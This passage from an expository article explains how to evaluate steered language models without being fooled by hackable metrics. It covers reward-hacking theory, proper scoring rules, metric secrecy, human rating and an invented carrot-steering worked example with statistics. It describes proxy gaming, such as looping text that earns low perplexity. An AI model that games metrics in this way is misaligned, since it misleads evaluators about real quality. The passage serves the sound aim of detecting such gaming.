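The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A language model with a length limit fits these assumptions if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the score comes at the end. The model samples its tokens, so the theorem applies to any score that an evaluator computes for each output and then averages. It doesn't cover measures of variety, which depend on the whole collection of outputs. The theorem still applies when only policies close to the best proxy reward are considered, because there are enough of them for the same argument to work.

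For any finite list of policies, some useful proxy is unhackable without being a copy of the true ranking. An evaluator who compares 14 steering strengths has such a list, but checking that a particular metric is unhackable on it requires knowing how good the 14 settings really are.

### What limited optimization changes

A hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition requires only that two policies exist that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, and training may never reach them. A proxy also counts as hackable in harmless cases, such as when a dishwashing robot could have solved climate change but scored badly on dishes. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and they leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization, or safe enough if small losses don't matter.

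*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker definition. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on a starting policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when optimization ends with a lower true reward than that policy had. In Gans' three-response example, average acceptability started at 0.743. Training with β = 0.01 raised it to 0.784, which isn't hacking by this definition, even though a gentler setting had reached 0.857. Training with β = 0.005 counts as hacking because it lowered average acceptability to 0.555.

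This standard is easier to meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense. The equivalent for steering is to require that a steered model does better than the unsteered one on the outcome users care about, and to try only a few settings.

Some metrics do have an optimum that a collapsed model can't reach. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses one based on the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a model gives text x a probability P(x) and the reference text turns out to be y, one form of the score is

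2P(y) − Σ P(x)²,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The best average comes only from matching the true probabilities. Suppose that three texts have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the earlier perplexity example. A model that matches them averages 0.38, one that writes all three equally often gets 0.33, and one that always writes the first gets 0. Output perplexity put the last of these first.

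The guarantee is less useful when the reference differs from the text we want, such as when the reference is ordinary text but the model should talk about carrots. Between two imperfect models, the one with the better score may still be less useful. Long texts also almost never match exactly, so evaluators have to apply the score to short passages, which may end before a loop develops.

### Secrecy, human readers and rules fixed in advance

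To make an imperfect metric harder to exploit, it is usually better to publish the metric and keep the test prompts private than to keep the metric itself secret. Secrecy stops developers from tuning to the metric on purpose, but text that repeats in a loop lowers output perplexity whether or not anyone knows that perplexity will be measured. Outsiders also can't find the flaws in a secret metric.

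Rotating between metrics helps less than it seems to. If each evaluation draws one of ten metrics at random, a model's expected score is the average of the ten. If all ten metrics score single outputs, their average does too, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies. Requiring a model to pass all ten is stricter, because looping text that does well on perplexity will fail a repetition count.

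Human readers can notice a fault that no one thought to measure, though they also get tired and disagree with each other. If a fault affects 5% of outputs, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. In Xenos and colleagues' study, people rated 296 outputs, and their ratings put the steering methods in the same order as the judge model had. This agreement is good evidence for the ranking, but not for the exact share of broken outputs.

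Fixing exclusion rules in advance limits the evaluator's freedom to choose which settings to drop. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, the rule against repetition removed a setting that would otherwise have weakened the paper's conclusion. The removal was justified, but a skeptical reader has less to check if the evaluator writes down such a rule before seeing any results.

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) shows how to justify a cutoff. It reports a loop when at least 30% of the 4-grams are repeats in two consecutive, overlapping windows of 32 words. To support this cutoff, the paper prints examples at several levels and repeats the analysis with other cutoffs. A fixed plan can also include tests designed to expose measurement errors. One of eight such tests in *The Randomness Floor* (2026) revealed a small drift during the experiment, so the paper recommends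 shuffling the order of future runs.

Fixed rules can't cover every way a model might break. If a new kind of failure appears, the evaluator should add a rule for it and report the results with and without the new rule.

### A worked evaluation

In this invented example, a developer wants a model to mention carrots in its answers and is choosing between strengths 1 and 2 for a steering vector. She collects 200 varied requests. Before running the model, she decides that an output succeeds only if it mentions carrots, reads well and answers the request, and that empty or unfinished outputs count as failures. She will choose the strength with more successes.

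She first tests her metrics on 200 outputs from each of five degenerate baselines:

| Baseline | Mentions carrots | Output perplexity | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 0% | No score | 0% |
| The same good story about carrots | 100% | 9.5 | 3% |
| "Carrot" repeated | 100% | 1.3 | 0% |
| Good answers about carrots, words shuffled | 100% | 900 | 0% |
| Steering strength 8 | 97% | 2.4 | 0% |

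The repeated word gets the best possible result on both separate scores, so she knows she can't use them to choose a strength. The joint count rejects nearly everything, but the fixed story still gets 3% because a few of the requests ask for a story. If all of them had, it would have scored close to 100%, and she could have caught it only by comparing outputs with each other.

She then runs the model:

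| Strength | Mentions carrots | Output perplexity | Loops | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11.0 | 0% | 4% |
| 1 | 46% | 11.6 | 2% | 41% |
| 2 | 82% | 7.9 | 38% | 29% |

Strength 2 does best on the separate scores, with the most mentions of carrots and the lowest perplexity, but strength 1 does better on the joint count, with 82 successes to 58. At strength 2, 106 of the 164 outputs that mention carrots fail. Only 76 outputs loop, so at least 30 of these failures have some other cause, such as ignoring the request.

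The low perplexity also hides damage to the outputs without loops. If looping outputs have a loss of 0.3 nats per token and all outputs are equally long, an overall perplexity of 7.9 means that the outputs without loops have a perplexity of about 23, twice that of the unsteered model.

With 200 prompts, a share p has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / 200).

This gives 41% ± 7 points and 29% ± 6 points. The ranges overlap slightly, but the model answered the same requests at both strengths, so she can compare the results request by request. Suppose the model succeeds on 50 requests at both strengths, on 32 only at strength 1, and on 8 only at strength 2. The difference is 12 ± 6 points. McNemar's test, which Yuan and Vlachos also use, uses only the 40 requests where the results differ. If the strengths were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 8 would occur about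 once in 5,000 tries.

If she had sampled three outputs per request, she couldn't have treated the 600 outputs as independent, because some requests are easier than others. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* handles this by resampling whole prompts when it estimates uncertainty. The 0% loop rate at strength 0 is also uncertain, since a true rate of 1.5% could still produce no loops in 200 outputs.

She tests strengths 0 and 1 again on 200 new requests and finds success rates of 5% and 39%, so the gain didn't come from picking the strength that happened to score higher. She still has to compare the outputs with each other, test the model's other abilities at strength 1, and check whether asking for carrots in the prompt works better. The best strength may also lie between 1 and 2, which she would need to test separately.

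### What to report

A reader can tell a working model from a broken one if the report contains:

- the share of outputs that meet all the criteria at once, next to the separate scores;
- the shares of outputs that were empty, looping, unfinished or excluded, and a statement of whether they count in the total;
- results for the unsteered model and for a simple prompt on the same requests;
- every strength tested, how the evaluator chose among them, and which requests were used only for the final test;
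- the scores of the degenerate baselines on every metric, including any that passed;
- a comparison between outputs, and each capability result separately, including tasks where the model has to write its own answer;
- the number of prompts, margins of error, length limit, decoding settings, and the judge's model and instructions;
- a random sample of complete outputs at the chosen strength, and some from the next strength up.
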